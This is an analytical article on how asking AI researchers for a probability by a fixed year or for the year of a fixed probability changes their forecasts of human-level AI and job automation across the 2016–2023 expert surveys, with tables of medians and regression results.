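# Asking for a probability or for a year: how question framing shifts AI researchers' timeline forecasts

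## The two ways of asking, and why they should agree

Researchers have polled experts about when machines will match human abilities since at least 1972, and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, counted 19 such surveys. Experts who are unsure of the date can still give a forecast in either of two formats. In the fixed-years framing, the survey specifies a future year, say 20 years ahead, and the expert gives the probability that the event will have happened by then. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the survey specifies a probability, say 50%, and the expert gives the number of years until the event is that probable. Both answers describe the same belief, so they should agree, but AI researchers' answers don't. In 2016, researchers asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of human-level AI gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the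 chance of it within 40 years gave a median answer of 30%.

*Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017) reported those two numbers from the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research project on the arrival and effects of human-level AI, and its collaborators run this survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

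### What the respondents read

The event in the question was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey team told respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work rather than whether anyone would adopt them. Both groups were also told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

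After that, the wordings differ. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, the fixed-probabilities version reads "How many years until you expect:" above three lines to fill in. The middle line is "a 50% probability of HLMI existing?" and the other two are the same with 10% and 90%. The fixed-years version reads "How likely is it that HLMI exists:" above the lines "in 10 years?", "in 20 years?" and "in 40 years?". The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) uses the same wordings.

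Respondents also forecast other milestones in the same two formats, including narrow tasks such as folding laundry and four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). The two versions of these questions match a little less closely, because fixed-probabilities respondents saw a verbal label beside each number ("small chance" for 10%, "even chance" for 50%, "high chance" for 90%) and fixed-years respondents saw none. The HLMI questions have no labels in either version, so they give a cleaner comparison.

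After answering questions about particular occupations, the same respondents forecast full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in all three surveys the 50% date for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI (2116 against 2047 in 2023), though the two sound like nearly the same event. To the extent that they are the same, this gap is also an effect of wording, but it is separate from the effect of asking for a probability or a year, since in 2016 it appeared within each framing.

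The fixed-probabilities format is the older one in surveys about human-level AI. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, asking by what year they would see a 10%, 50% and 90% probability of HLMI. They used a weaker definition of HLMI, a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Sandberg and Bostrom had put almost the same question to a conference audience in 2011. Psychologists who study forecasting had used the fixed-years format, and the 2016 team included both formats.

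The choice of framing matters when comparing surveys over time. Earlier polls had put the median date for a 50% chance between 2035 and 2050. When Grace compared the 2016 survey with them, she used only the fixed-probabilities half, which gave 2057. Including the other half would have mixed the effect of different wording with any real change in opinion.

### One curve, read from either axis

A single curve, the cumulative probability $F(t)$, can describe a person's beliefs about when an event will happen. It gives the probability they assign to the event happening within the next $t$ years. The curve can never fall, because anything that has happened by year 20 has also happened by year 50. Respondents to a fixed-years question give the curve's height at set dates, such as $F(10)$, $F(20)$ and $F(50)$. Respondents to a fixed-probabilities question give the dates at which the curve reaches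 10%, 50% and 90%.

For concreteness, take a person who thinks that HLMI, for as long as it has not arrived, has a steady 3% yearly rate of arriving (statisticians call this a constant hazard). The curve is then

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-0.03t}$$

and turning the formula around gives the date for any probability $p$:

$$t = -\frac{\ln(1-p)}{0.03}$$

Here is how this person would fill in each version of the question.

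| Fixed-years question | Answer | Fixed-probabilities question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 26% | Years until a 10% chance | 3.5 |
| Chance within 20 years | 45% | Years until a 50% chance | 23 |
| Chance within 50 years | 78% | Years until a 90% chance | 77 |

All six answers lie on the same curve, and either set is enough to determine it. A consistent person could therefore give either set, even though the two might seem at first to come from different people. If the hazard is constant, a 26% chance within 10 years implies a rate of 3% a year, and so does a 50% chance by year 23.

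Real beliefs need not follow such a neat formula, and three points don't determine the rest of the curve. The ESPAI analysts fit a gamma curve to them, which has two adjustable numbers, one for shape and one for scale (the constant hazard is the simplest case). Such a curve usually can't pass through all three points exactly, so the analysts take the closest fit. A perfectly consistent person whose beliefs have some other shape might therefore get slightly different curves from the two sets of answers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) make nearly this point in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, where they say that the two framings sample different points on the curve, because each asks only three questions, but are otherwise "logically equivalent".

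The belief that the event may never happen fits badly into the fixed-probabilities format. Someone who gives HLMI a 15% chance of never arriving can answer every fixed-years question but has no date to offer for a 90% chance, because their curve levels off at 85%. Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a "never" box, and 16.5% ticked it for the 90% line, against 4.1% for the 50% line. In the 2023 ESPAI, the analysts converted "never" into 100 million years. This makes averages of the raw dates unreliable but hardly affects a median, where "never" counts as later than everyone else's answer.

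The two framings should also give matching medians for whole groups, as they should give matching answers for single people, and checking this requires no curve fitting. A person's 50% date falls at year 40 or sooner exactly when that person gives year 40 a chance of 50% or more. In the fixed-probabilities half of the 2016 sample, the median date for a 50% chance was 40 years, so at least half of those people put it at 40 years or sooner. If the other half of the sample held the same mix of beliefs, at least half of them should have given year 40 a chance of 50% or more. Their median should therefore have been at least 50%, but it was 30%.

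### Random halves of one sample

This argument assumes that the two groups hold the same mix of beliefs, and random assignment justifies that assumption. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) describes splitting respondents in half, with one half giving years and the other giving probabilities. In 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned the framings in a one-to-one ratio. They kept each respondent in the same framing for the entire survey to reduce confusion, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

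Random assignment makes the two halves alike, apart from chance differences, in everything that might shift a forecast, including seniority, country of training, general optimism, and traits nobody thought to measure. If the halves then give different forecasts, the cause is either the wording or chance. Chance is a weak explanation in the larger surveys, such as the 2023 survey, which had 1,714 usable answers to the HLMI question.

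Nobody in these surveys answered both versions of the question about the same milestone, so the data can't show how many respondents would contradict themselves, or whether they would change an answer if they noticed. A respondent who gives HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years might have put the 50% date well past year 40 if asked for a year instead, and those two answers would be consistent.

Data cleaning also slightly weakened the randomization, because it did not treat the two halves quite alike. In 2023 the team threw out 555 answers in which the probabilities fell as the years went on, which is impossible for cumulative probabilities. They dropped another 117 in which the three probabilities added up to 100%, from people who had given falling probabilities on some other question. Presumably these respondents were dividing 100% among the three dates. The 117 must all have come from the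 fixed-years half, since the other half's fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% add up to 150%. The discarded answers make up less than 4% of the 17,793 that the team checked, which is too few to move a median very far.

### Two measures of the gap, and two kinds of forecast

One can measure the gap between the two framings in percentage points at a fixed year, or in years at a fixed probability. In the 2016 result, the forecast probability 40 years ahead was 50% in one half of the sample and 30% in the other, a gap of 20 points. The best-known 2023 result is a gap of 17 years in the 50% date for HLMI, which was 17 years ahead in the fixed-probabilities half and 34 years ahead in the fixed-years half.

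The steepness of the curve determines how a difference in probability converts into a difference in years. The example curve from the table climbs about 1.5 percentage points a year near its 50% mark and only 0.3 points a year near its 90% mark. A 3-point disagreement therefore equals about two years near the 50% mark and about ten years near the 90% mark. For a distant milestone, whose curve is nearly flat, a gap of many decades may correspond to a difference of only a few percentage points.

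The 2016 halves can be compared directly at year 40 partly by luck. The other fixed-years questions, on tasks, occupations and FAOL, name 10, 20 and 50 years. The HLMI question names 40 instead of 50 because of a typo, according to AI Impacts, and 40 years happened to be the median answer from the fixed-probabilities half. The team kept the 40 in later surveys so that results would stay comparable, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) again lists 10, 20 and 40 years. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues used 40 years for people recontacted from 2016 and 50 for new respondents.

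The supplement to the 2017 paper incorrectly lists the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50, a second error that can mislead readers of the 2016 results. The journal version of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) repeats it. According to the printout of the questions, respondents saw 10, 20 and 50 years, or 10, 20 and 40 for HLMI.

The published numbers also come in two kinds. A median answer is the middle response to a single question. For a combined forecast, the analysts pool both framings, fit a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers, average the curves at each future year, and read dates off the resulting curve. For HLMI in 2016, the median answer in the fixed-probabilities half was 40 years and the combined forecast was 45. For FAOL, the figures were 90 and 122.

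Median answers involve no assumptions about the shape of anyone's beliefs, but they allow a direct comparison only where the two halves of the sample happen to share a year or a probability. Fitted curves allow a comparison at any year or probability. For instance, fixed-years respondents never name a 50% date, so a figure like the 34 years from 2023 has to come from a curve or some other way of filling in between their answers. Measuring the gap with curves requires a separate curve for each half, which Grace and colleagues plotted for HLMI in their 2017 supplement. The headline forecast can't be used for this because it averages the two halves together. Comparing the 40-year median with the 45-year combined forecast would give a gap of five years, but that number mixes the effect of the wording with the effect of averaging curves.

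## The size of the gap in each survey

AI Impacts first saw the gap among members of the public, when it tested its questions before the 2016 survey on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers gave later forecasts in the fixed-years framing, as the AI researchers then did in the survey. *Chance date bias*, AI Impacts' short page about the effect, counts the pilots and the survey together as "modest evidence" for it. The pilots' contribution is hard to judge, because neither this page nor AI Impacts' write-up of the 2016 results gives the number of workers, the design or any figures. One account describes the workers' forecasts as "consistently" later, and the other as later for most of the questions. Still, the pilots suggest that the effect isn't limited to AI researchers.

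### The 2016 survey

In 2016, 259 researchers answered the HLMI question, about 130 in each framing. That count includes some answers that the team later removed as unusable. In the fixed-probabilities half, the median answers were 15 years for a 10% chance, 40 years for a 50% chance and 100 years for a 90% chance. In the fixed-years half, the median answers were a 1% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 years and 30% within 40 years.

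Besides the 20-point gap at year 40, these answers allow one more direct comparison, between the dates for a 10% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years half, the median chance at year 20 was 10%, so the median 10% date was 20 years, by the same reasoning as for year 40. In the other half it was 15 years, a gap of 5 years. The gap was larger for the 50% date, but its size is unclear because the median answers in the fixed-years half stop at 30%. Extending them past year 40, either in a straight line or along a gamma curve, gives a 50% date of about 60 years and a gap of about 20 years. The 2023 answers suggest that these estimates may be too low.

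Grace and colleagues also ran a regression, which they report in the supplement to their 2017 paper. They took the 50% date from each respondent's fitted curve and estimated how its logarithm varied with the framing and with the respondent's gender, citation count, seniority and region of undergraduate study. The coefficient on the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.34. Since the outcome is a logarithm, the coefficient translates into a ratio:

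$$e^{-0.34} \approx 0.71$$

Respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing gave timelines about 29% shorter than otherwise similar respondents in the fixed-years framing. For example, a timeline of 56 years in the fixed-years framing would correspond to about 40 years in the fixed-probabilities framing.

On its own, this is weak evidence. The standard error is 0.17, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 49% shorter dates. The p-value, which is the chance of a coefficient at least this far from zero if framing made no difference, is 0.044, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. Because the regression has eight such coefficients, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that at least one would fall below 0.05 by luck. There is a stronger case for testing framing separately than for the other seven, because the team randomized it.

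A less obvious weakness is that the regression depends on the gamma curves. The median answer for year 40 was 30%, so at least half of the fixed-years respondents never gave a probability as high as 50%. Their 50% dates are extrapolated from the curves. The raw medians don't depend on any curve and show a gap in the same direction, so they are better evidence for the 2016 result.

The FAOL sample was much smaller, with 97 answers, or about 50 in each framing. The median answers were 50, 90 and 200 years in the fixed-probabilities half. In the fixed-years half they were 0% within 10 years, 0.01% within 20 years and 3% within 50 years. Grace and colleagues' supplement gives the middle date as 100 years instead of 90, which a slightly different rule for discarding answers could account for in a sample this small. The two halves can be compared directly at year 50, where the median chance was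 10% in the fixed-probabilities half and 3% in the fixed-years half. This gap of seven points is smaller than the 20 points for HLMI, but it is a factor of three, and because the curve rises so slowly, it may well correspond to a difference of decades.

### The 2019 survey

In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked new respondents about *human-level* machine intelligence, reached when machines can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them in 2019. The tasks came from O*NET, a widely used database of current occupations, and respondents were told to ignore any reserved for humans by law or custom. This milestone is easier than the ESPAI's HLMI, which covers every task, so the dates from the two surveys aren't strictly comparable. The gap between framings is easier to compare across the surveys, because both halves of the 2019 sample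 read the same definition.

The test of framing was again a regression on the logarithm of each person's 50% date, this time with 289 respondents. In the model with all the predictors, the coefficient on the fixed-probabilities framing was −0.57, with a standard error of 0.195. Zhang and colleagues describe this as timelines "57% shorter", apparently reading the coefficient straight off as a percentage. Converted in the same way as the 2016 figure, it gives

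$$e^{-0.57} \approx 0.57$$

so the dates were 57% as long, which is 43% shorter. (The slip is easy to miss here, because 0.567 is the one number $x$ for which $e^{-x} = x$.) The 95% range runs from 17% shorter to 61% shorter.

This is stronger evidence than the 2016 regression, though Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their significant results would remain significant under Holm's correction, which lowers the p-value threshold when a study runs many tests. The framing coefficient narrowly misses that threshold. With sixteen predictors in the model, the strongest needs a p-value of about 0.003, and the framing coefficient and its standard error imply about 0.004. The correction also seems too strict for framing. It guards against testing many predictors and reporting whichever stands out, but framing was the only predictor the researchers had randomized, and the 2016 survey had already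 shown which direction to expect.

Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had taken the 2016 survey. They could match 49 of them to their earlier answers, and each answered the original HLMI question in the same framing as before. The 27 people in the fixed-probabilities framing gave median answers of 20, 40 and 100 years. The 22 in the fixed-years framing gave median chances of 1% within 10 years, 4% within 20 years and 10% within 40 years. At year 40, the median chance was therefore 50% in the fixed-probabilities group and 10% in the fixed-years group, a gap of 40 points.

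That is the largest HLMI gap in any of these surveys, and it opened up because the two groups moved differently. In the fixed-years group, the median chance within 40 years had been 22% in 2016, so these people had become more doubtful, and a test on their paired answers gave a p-value of 0.03. The fixed-probabilities group shows no such shift (p = 0.86). Its median 50% date even came a little closer, from 47 years to 40. (The 47 is probably a 2016 answer of 50 years, recounted from 2019, since the three medians listed for 2016 are 17, 47 and 97.)

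The combined forecast for these 49 people moved from 2062 to 2076, but the shift seems to come almost entirely from one framing rather than from a general loss of confidence. The group given that framing had 22 people, too few to support strong conclusions. Still, the result shows that framing can affect an apparent trend as well as a date, even when the same people answer the same question twice.

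### 2023, and what it implies about 2022

The 2023 survey provides the best measurement, because 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI. The figures of 17 and 34 years come from Grace and colleagues' separate curves for the two halves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published, gives the median answers. The medians in the fixed-probabilities half were 5 years until a 10% chance, 20 years until 50% and 50 years until 90%. The medians in the fixed-years half were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years.

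In this survey, the raw medians can be compared directly at three points. The median chance at year 20 was 50% in the fixed-probabilities half and 30% in the fixed-years half. The median date for a 10% chance was 5 years away in the fixed-probabilities half and 10 years away in the fixed-years half. For a 50% chance, it was 20 and 40 years away. The gap between the 50% dates is therefore 20 years using the raw medians and 17 using the fitted curves, and by either measure the fixed-years date is twice as far away.

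The estimates of 34 and 40 years for the same half of the sample differ because averaging everyone's curves at each future year gives the mean probability rather than the median. In the fixed-years half, Adamczewski reports mean answers of 34.7% for year 20 and 54.6% for year 40. A straight line between those two points crosses 50% at about year 35, so the published 34 is close to what the raw answers imply without any gamma curve. The 2023 gap is therefore much better supported than the gap in the 2016 regression, where many of the 50% dates were extrapolations.

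For FAOL there were 774 usable answers. The median answers were 40, 70 and 100 years in the fixed-probabilities half, and 0%, 2% and 10% within 10, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-years half. The median date for a 10% chance was therefore 10 years later in the fixed-years half, at 50 years rather than 40. The two sets of answers diverge quickly after that. The fixed-probabilities half reaches a 50% chance by year 70. To match that, the fixed-years half's median would have to rise 40 percentage points between years 50 and 70, after rising only 10 points in the first 50 years. Nobody in that half gave a probability for any year beyond 50, so the gap at the 50% mark can't be measured without a long extrapolation.

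Some other differences in the 2023 data help to put the HLMI gap in proportion:

- Respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, by Grace and colleagues' combined forecasts, so the wording mattered more than this, the clearest demographic divide in the survey.
- Asking about occupations instead of tasks mattered more than either, adding 50 years to the median 50% date within the fixed-probabilities half.
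- Individual disagreement was also larger than the gap. In the fixed-probabilities half, the middle 70% of respondents gave 50% dates for HLMI that ranged from 7 to 50 years.

Grace and colleagues report in the journal version of their paper that the fixed-years framing again produced later forecasts in 2022, when 461 people gave usable answers about HLMI and 202 about FAOL. Their account of the effect gives separate dates for each framing only for 2023, so the size of the 2022 gap is unclear.

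A rough guess at the 2022 gap is still possible. The combined forecast for HLMI that year was 37 years. A curve that averages two others must reach 50% somewhere between the dates at which those two reach it, so if fixed years gave later dates, the fixed-years half was above 37 years and the fixed-probabilities half was below it. Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test to compare the raw 50% dates from the fixed-probabilities half in 2022 and 2023. The test drops the most extreme answers at both ends before averaging, so a few very distant dates can't distort the result. The average fell by 12.5 years, with a 95% range of 7.6 to 17.4. Adding 12.5 to that half's 2023 figure of 17 years gives about 30 years for 2022, and the fixed-years half might then have been in the mid-40s. This is only a guess because the calculation mixes two kinds of average, but it suggests a gap of the same order as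 in 2023.

### The gap against a year of AI news

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods for forecasting advanced AI, cites this drop as an example of how fast expert opinion has moved. The gap between the framings in 2023 was 17 years, so changing the wording shifted the forecast more than fourteen months of unusually rapid progress did.

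Wording nonetheless does not explain the drop. The team used the same two framings in equal proportions both times, and the forecast from the fixed-probabilities half alone fell by about the same amount. Grace and colleagues add that even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is below the 2022 combined forecast of 37. Any weighting of the two 2023 halves would give a forecast between 17 and 34 years, so none could have reproduced the 2022 result. The margin is small, though, because in calendar years the later 2023 figure is 2057 and the 2022 forecast is 2059, or 2060 after the team improved its code and data cleaning and recalculated it.

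### Whether the gap has changed

AI Impacts ran a fourth edition of ESPAI in 2024. In July 2025, Grace wrote that the results should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's (2025) question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. AI Impacts' FAQ said the same in October. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 edition as the most recent large survey of experts, so the comparison ends with 2023.

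The table's third and fourth columns show median answers, and the last column shows the date when the combined forecast reaches 50%. The 2019 forecasts combine the gamma curves by taking the median of their shape and scale parameters, instead of averaging the curves at each year as the other forecasts do.

| Survey | Answers | Fixed probabilities: years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Fixed years: chance by each year | Gap between the framings | Combined forecast |
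|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 259 | 15, 40, 100 | 1%, 10%, 30% (years 10, 20, 40) | 20 points at year 40; dates 29% shorter under fixed probabilities (regression) | 2061 |
| Human-level machine intelligence, 2019, new respondents | 289 | – | – | Dates 43% shorter under fixed probabilities (regression) | 2060 |
| HLMI, 2019, recontacted respondents | 49 | 20, 40, 100 | 1%, 4%, 10% (years 10, 20, 40) | 40 points at year 40 | 2076 |
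| HLMI, 2022 | 461 | – | – | Later under fixed years | 2060 |
| HLMI, 2023 | 1,714 | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% (years 10, 20, 40) | 20 points at year 20; 20 years at the 50% mark (17 from fitted curves) | 2047 |
| FAOL, 2016 | 97 | 50, 90, 200 | 0%, 0.01%, 3% (years 10, 20, 50) | 7 points at year 50 | 2138 |
| FAOL, 2022 | 202 | – | – | Later under fixed years | 2164 |
| FAOL, 2023 | 774 | 40, 70, 100 | 0%, 2%, 10% (years 10, 20, 50) | 10 years at the 10% mark | 2116 |

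For HLMI, the gap was 20 percentage points in both the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Each time, one half of respondents gave a median 50% chance of HLMI by a year for which the other half gave only 30%. The two halves' dates for a 10% chance were also 5 years apart in both surveys.

Between 2016 and 2023, the forecasts moved much closer to the present. The median 50% date in the fixed-probabilities half fell from 40 years away to 20. In the fixed-years half, respondents in 2016 gave a 10% chance for year 20 and a 30% chance for year 40, and by 2023 respondents gave those chances for years 10 and 20. At the 10% mark, the two framings were still 5 years apart, but the dates had moved from 15 and 20 years away to 5 and 10, so the gap grew in proportion to the forecasts.

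It is harder to tell whether the gap also grew at the 50% mark. In 2023, the fixed-years framing put that mark twice as far away as the fixed-probabilities framing did. For 2016, extending the medians in a straight line gives about 60 years against 40, or one and a half times as far. But the same method applied to the 2023 answers for years 10 and 20 would have predicted a 50% chance by year 30, and the median respondent didn't reach 50% until year 40. If the 2016 extension is too early by the same proportion, the true figure was about 80 years, and the ratio was already two to one. The regressions imply that fixed-years timelines were about 1.4 times as long as fixed-probabilities ones in 2016 and 1.8 times as long in 2019, but the 95% ranges (1.0 to 2.0 and 1.2 to 2.6) overlap too heavily to show whether the gap grew.

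For full automation of labor (FAOL), the median answers to the two framings can be compared at year 50 in 2016 and at the 10% mark in 2023, so they don't show how the gap changed on the same basis. The gap was in the same direction in all three editions of the survey.

Because the gap is so persistent, comparing results across framings can hide a large change of opinion. The median 50% date for HLMI was 40 years away in the fixed-probabilities half of the 2016 survey and also 40 years away in the fixed-years half of the 2023 survey. A reader comparing only those two figures might conclude that researchers' expectations had not changed in seven years, although the median time to HLMI had roughly halved within each framing.

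## Where the gap is large, small or reversed

Naming the year delays some forecasts more than others. In 2016, both halves gave truck driving a 50% chance of being automated within 10 years. For the job of AI researcher, the fixed-probabilities half put a 50% chance of automation 50 years away, but the fixed-years half gave only a 10% chance of it happening within 50 years. All figures are medians from AI Impacts' write-up of the survey.

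Even for truck drivers, the two halves agreed on the date with a 50% chance that the job would be automatable, but the fixed-years half was less sure that it would happen soon after that. The fixed-probabilities half expected a 90% chance by year 20. The fixed-years half gave a 75% chance by year 20 and a 95% chance by year 50, and a straight line between those answers reaches 90% a little after year 40.

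### Later curves and flatter curves

There are two patterns here, and it helps to define them separately. For any probability $p$, the gap in years between the framings is

$$D(p) = t_{\text{years}}(p) - t_{\text{probs}}(p)$$

where $t_{\text{years}}(p)$ is the date at which the fixed-years half's median answers reach $p$, and $t_{\text{probs}}(p)$ is the same date for the fixed-probabilities half. If the fixed-years curve is *later*, $D(p)$ is positive at every probability. If it is *flatter*, $D(p)$ is zero or negative at lower probabilities and becomes positive at higher ones, so the two curves meet or cross.

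AI researcher is a clear case of a later curve. The two halves' dates for a 10% chance were 25 and 50 years away, and by year 50 the fixed-probabilities half had already reached 50%. Surgeon has a later curve too: the fixed-probabilities half gave a 10% chance by year 10 and 90% by year 50, where the fixed-years half gave 5% and 50%. Truck driver has a flatter curve, at least from the middle upwards. (The first year named in the question was 10, so the answers can't show whether the fixed-years half would also have reached 10% sooner.)

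Some results mix these patterns. For retail salespeople, the gap between framings was small at the 50% mark (13.5 versus about 17 years) but large at the 90% mark (20 versus about 49 years). The 2023 answers about HLMI are also mixed, since the fixed-years dates were twice as far away at both the 10% and 50% marks. The whole curve is therefore later, and the gap in years widens as the probability rises.

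### The 32 tasks of 2016

Respondents to the 2016 survey also made forecasts for a random four of 32 narrow tasks. A task counted as feasible if a lab with ample resources could get AI to do it in under a year. Grace and colleagues list 24 to 52 respondents per task across both framings. Zhang and colleagues break 20 of the tasks down by framing, with 10 to 29 people in each group.

Medians from groups this small are very noisy. With 18 people, a 95% confidence interval for the median is roughly as wide as the middle half of the answers. For composing a Top 40 song, the middle half of the fixed-years answers for year 10 ran from 12% to 78%, so the median of 28% could easily have been much higher or lower. Small differences in data cleaning also affect the medians. For beating the best StarCraft players, AI Impacts gives a fixed-years median of 70% at year 10, while Zhang and colleagues give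 55%, presumably because the two groups excluded different answers.

No single task tells us much, so it is better to count across tasks. The counts below come from simple comparisons of the medians that AI Impacts published. The survey team did not report these counts.

For 15 of the tasks, the fixed-probabilities half gave a median of exactly 10 years for a 50% chance. If framing made no difference, the fixed-years half should have given a median chance of about 50% at year 10. Their median was below 50% for seven tasks, exactly 50% for five, and above 50% for three (transcribing speech, assembling LEGO and imitating a particular singer). This is weak evidence that the fixed-years framing produces later forecasts, because chance alone would split the ten tasks that differed at least as unevenly as seven to three about one time in three.

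But these 15 tasks understate the effect. For another 13 tasks, the fixed-probabilities half put the 50% date 3 to 8.5 years away, so the fixed-years median for year 10 should have been comfortably above 50%. It was above 50% for only four, exactly 50% for four, and below 50% for five. The widest gap was for beating the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played. The fixed-probabilities half gave this a 50% chance within 8.5 years, while the fixed-years half gave it a 10% chance within 10 years.

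The gap is much clearer at the 90% mark. The fixed-probabilities half expected nine of the tasks to be 90% likely within 10 years. The other half, who were asked directly about year 10, gave those tasks median probabilities of 40% to 90%, and only the video game Angry Birds reached 90%. For four of the nine, the median was still below 90% at year 20.

A broader check uses every task whose 90% date fell exactly on one of the named years (10, 20 or 50). For 14 of these 16 tasks, the fixed-years median was below 90%. If framing made no difference and the tasks were independent, a split this uneven would occur about 1 time in 240. Each respondent forecast four tasks, so the tasks aren't fully independent and such a split is more likely than that, but it is still much stronger evidence than the seven-to-three split at the 50% mark.

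Little can be compared at the low end, because most of the 10% dates came before year 10. For three tasks, the half of respondents given fixed probabilities put a 10% chance exactly 10 years away. The fixed-years medians for that year were 20% (translating a newly discovered language), 5% (proving publishable theorems) and 1% (writing a bestseller). One is above 10% and two are below, which doesn't show whether the curves differ consistently at low probabilities.

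The table gives the medians for some milestones that illustrate each pattern.

| Milestone, 2016 | Fixed probabilities: years until 10%, 50%, 90% | Fixed years: chance by years 10, 20, 50 | Fixed-years curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 25, 50, 100 | 0%, 1%, 10% | Later |
| Surgeon | 10, 30, 50 | 5%, 20%, 50% | Later |
| Go with human-sized practice | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | 10%, 25%, 60% | Later |
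| Bestselling fiction | 10, 30, 50 | 1%, 25%, 62.5% | Later |
| Publishable theorems | 10, 50, 90 | 5%, 20%, 40% | Later |
| Truck driver | 5, 10, 20 | 50%, 75%, 95% | Flatter |
| Assembling LEGO | 5, 10, 15 | 57.5%, 85%, 99% | Flatter |
| Imitating a singer | 5, 10, 20 | 60%, 75%, 99% | Flatter |
| Putnam mathematics contest | 15, 35, 55 | 5%, 20%, 50% | Flatter |
| Transcribing speech | 5, 10, 20 | 65%, 95%, 99% | Earlier |
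| Translating a newly discovered language | 10, 20, 50 | 20%, 50%, 95% | Earlier or level |

The two halves' forecasts cross most clearly for LEGO and the imitation of a singer, where the fixed-years half gave a higher probability at year 10 but a lower one by the time the other half reached 90%. The forecasts probably cross for the Putnam contest too, though this depends on drawing a straight line between the fixed-years answers, which puts the 10% date at about year 13 instead of 15. Four more tasks (making video from a new angle, playing all Atari games, writing simple Python code and answering open-ended questions) resemble truck driving, with no gap at the 50% mark and a clear one at 90%.

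The gap is large for AI researcher and HLMI, which are both far off, but distance can't be the only thing that sets its size, unless the small sample for publishable theorems (about 15 people in each framing) is misleading. The fixed-probabilities half put a 50% chance 50 years away for both theorems and AI researcher. The fixed-years half gave theorems a 40% chance within 50 years and AI researcher a 10% chance.

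The last two rows show a small reversal of the usual effect. The fixed-years half gave speech transcription a 65% chance by year 10, compared with 50% in the other half, and a 95% chance by year 20, compared with 90%. Rounding could explain some of the difference, because a person who means 8 or 9 years may write 10. With fewer than 20 people in each half, chance could explain the rest.

### Reversals in 2019

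The 2019 survey has stronger exceptions. Zhang and colleagues asked about 22 milestones, 18 of them carried over from 2016, but used horizons of 1, 5 and 10 years instead of 10, 20 and 50. They also asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public" rather than when it would be feasible. Both framings used this new wording, so the wording alone shouldn't create a gap between them.

For five milestones, the fixed-probabilities half again put a 50% chance exactly 10 years away. The fixed-years medians for year 10 were all higher than 50%:

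- 60% for recognizing an object after seeing one image of it
- 70% for driving better than the median human
- 70% for writing simple Python code
- 80% for folding laundry
- 85% for writing a history essay

The history essay shows how completely the direction can change. In 2016, the 50% date was 7 years away in the fixed-probabilities half and 20 years away in the fixed-years half. In 2019, it was 10 years away in the fixed-probabilities half and 5 in the fixed-years half. (The 2019 question described a college essay rather than a high-school one, which is harder, but both halves read the same description.)

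The usual gap remained for some tasks. For winning the finals of a leading hacking contest, the fixed-probabilities half gave a 50% date of 5 years, but the fixed-years half gave only a 20% chance by year 5. For translation as good as an untrained bilingual's, the corresponding chance was 30%. For composing a Top 40 song, the fixed-probabilities half gave a 50% date of 5.5 years, and the fixed-years half gave a 15% chance by year 5.

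The 2019 question named years as close as 1 and 5, so its answers also show the lower part of the curve, which is mostly missing from the 2016 task answers. For finding a serious software vulnerability, the fixed-years half gave a flatter curve. The fixed-probabilities half gave 3, 6 and 10 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% marks. The fixed-years half reached 10% at year 1 and 50% at year 5, both sooner, but gave only 80% at year 10. The fixed-years half also gave earlier forecasts at the low end for other milestones. For Python code, the fixed-probabilities half gave 5 years for a 10% chance, while the fixed-years half gave a 40% chance at year 5.

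These groups are about as small as the 2016 ones (11 to 23 people for the milestones above), so any one reversal could be luck. Five reversals out of five are harder to attribute to luck, particularly because respondents in the same survey showed the usual gap for human-level machine intelligence. I expect the choice of years matters here, because year 10 was the nearest option in 2016 and the most distant in 2019. An explanation of the framing effect should account for both results.

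### Retail salespeople in 2023

The 2023 survey could settle much of this because it collected about 250 estimates per task, or roughly 125 per framing. But Grace and colleagues published the task results only with both framings combined. Neither publication includes a table by framing, though one could be made from the raw answers, which are public alongside Adamczewski's code.

Adamczewski breaks down one occupation, retail salesperson. In the fixed-years half, the median chance given for 2043 was 50%. In the fixed-probabilities half, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier date for a 50% chance. If the two halves had held the same beliefs, only about 15% of the fixed-years respondents should have given 2043 a chance below 50%. But at least a quarter of them gave it 30% or less.

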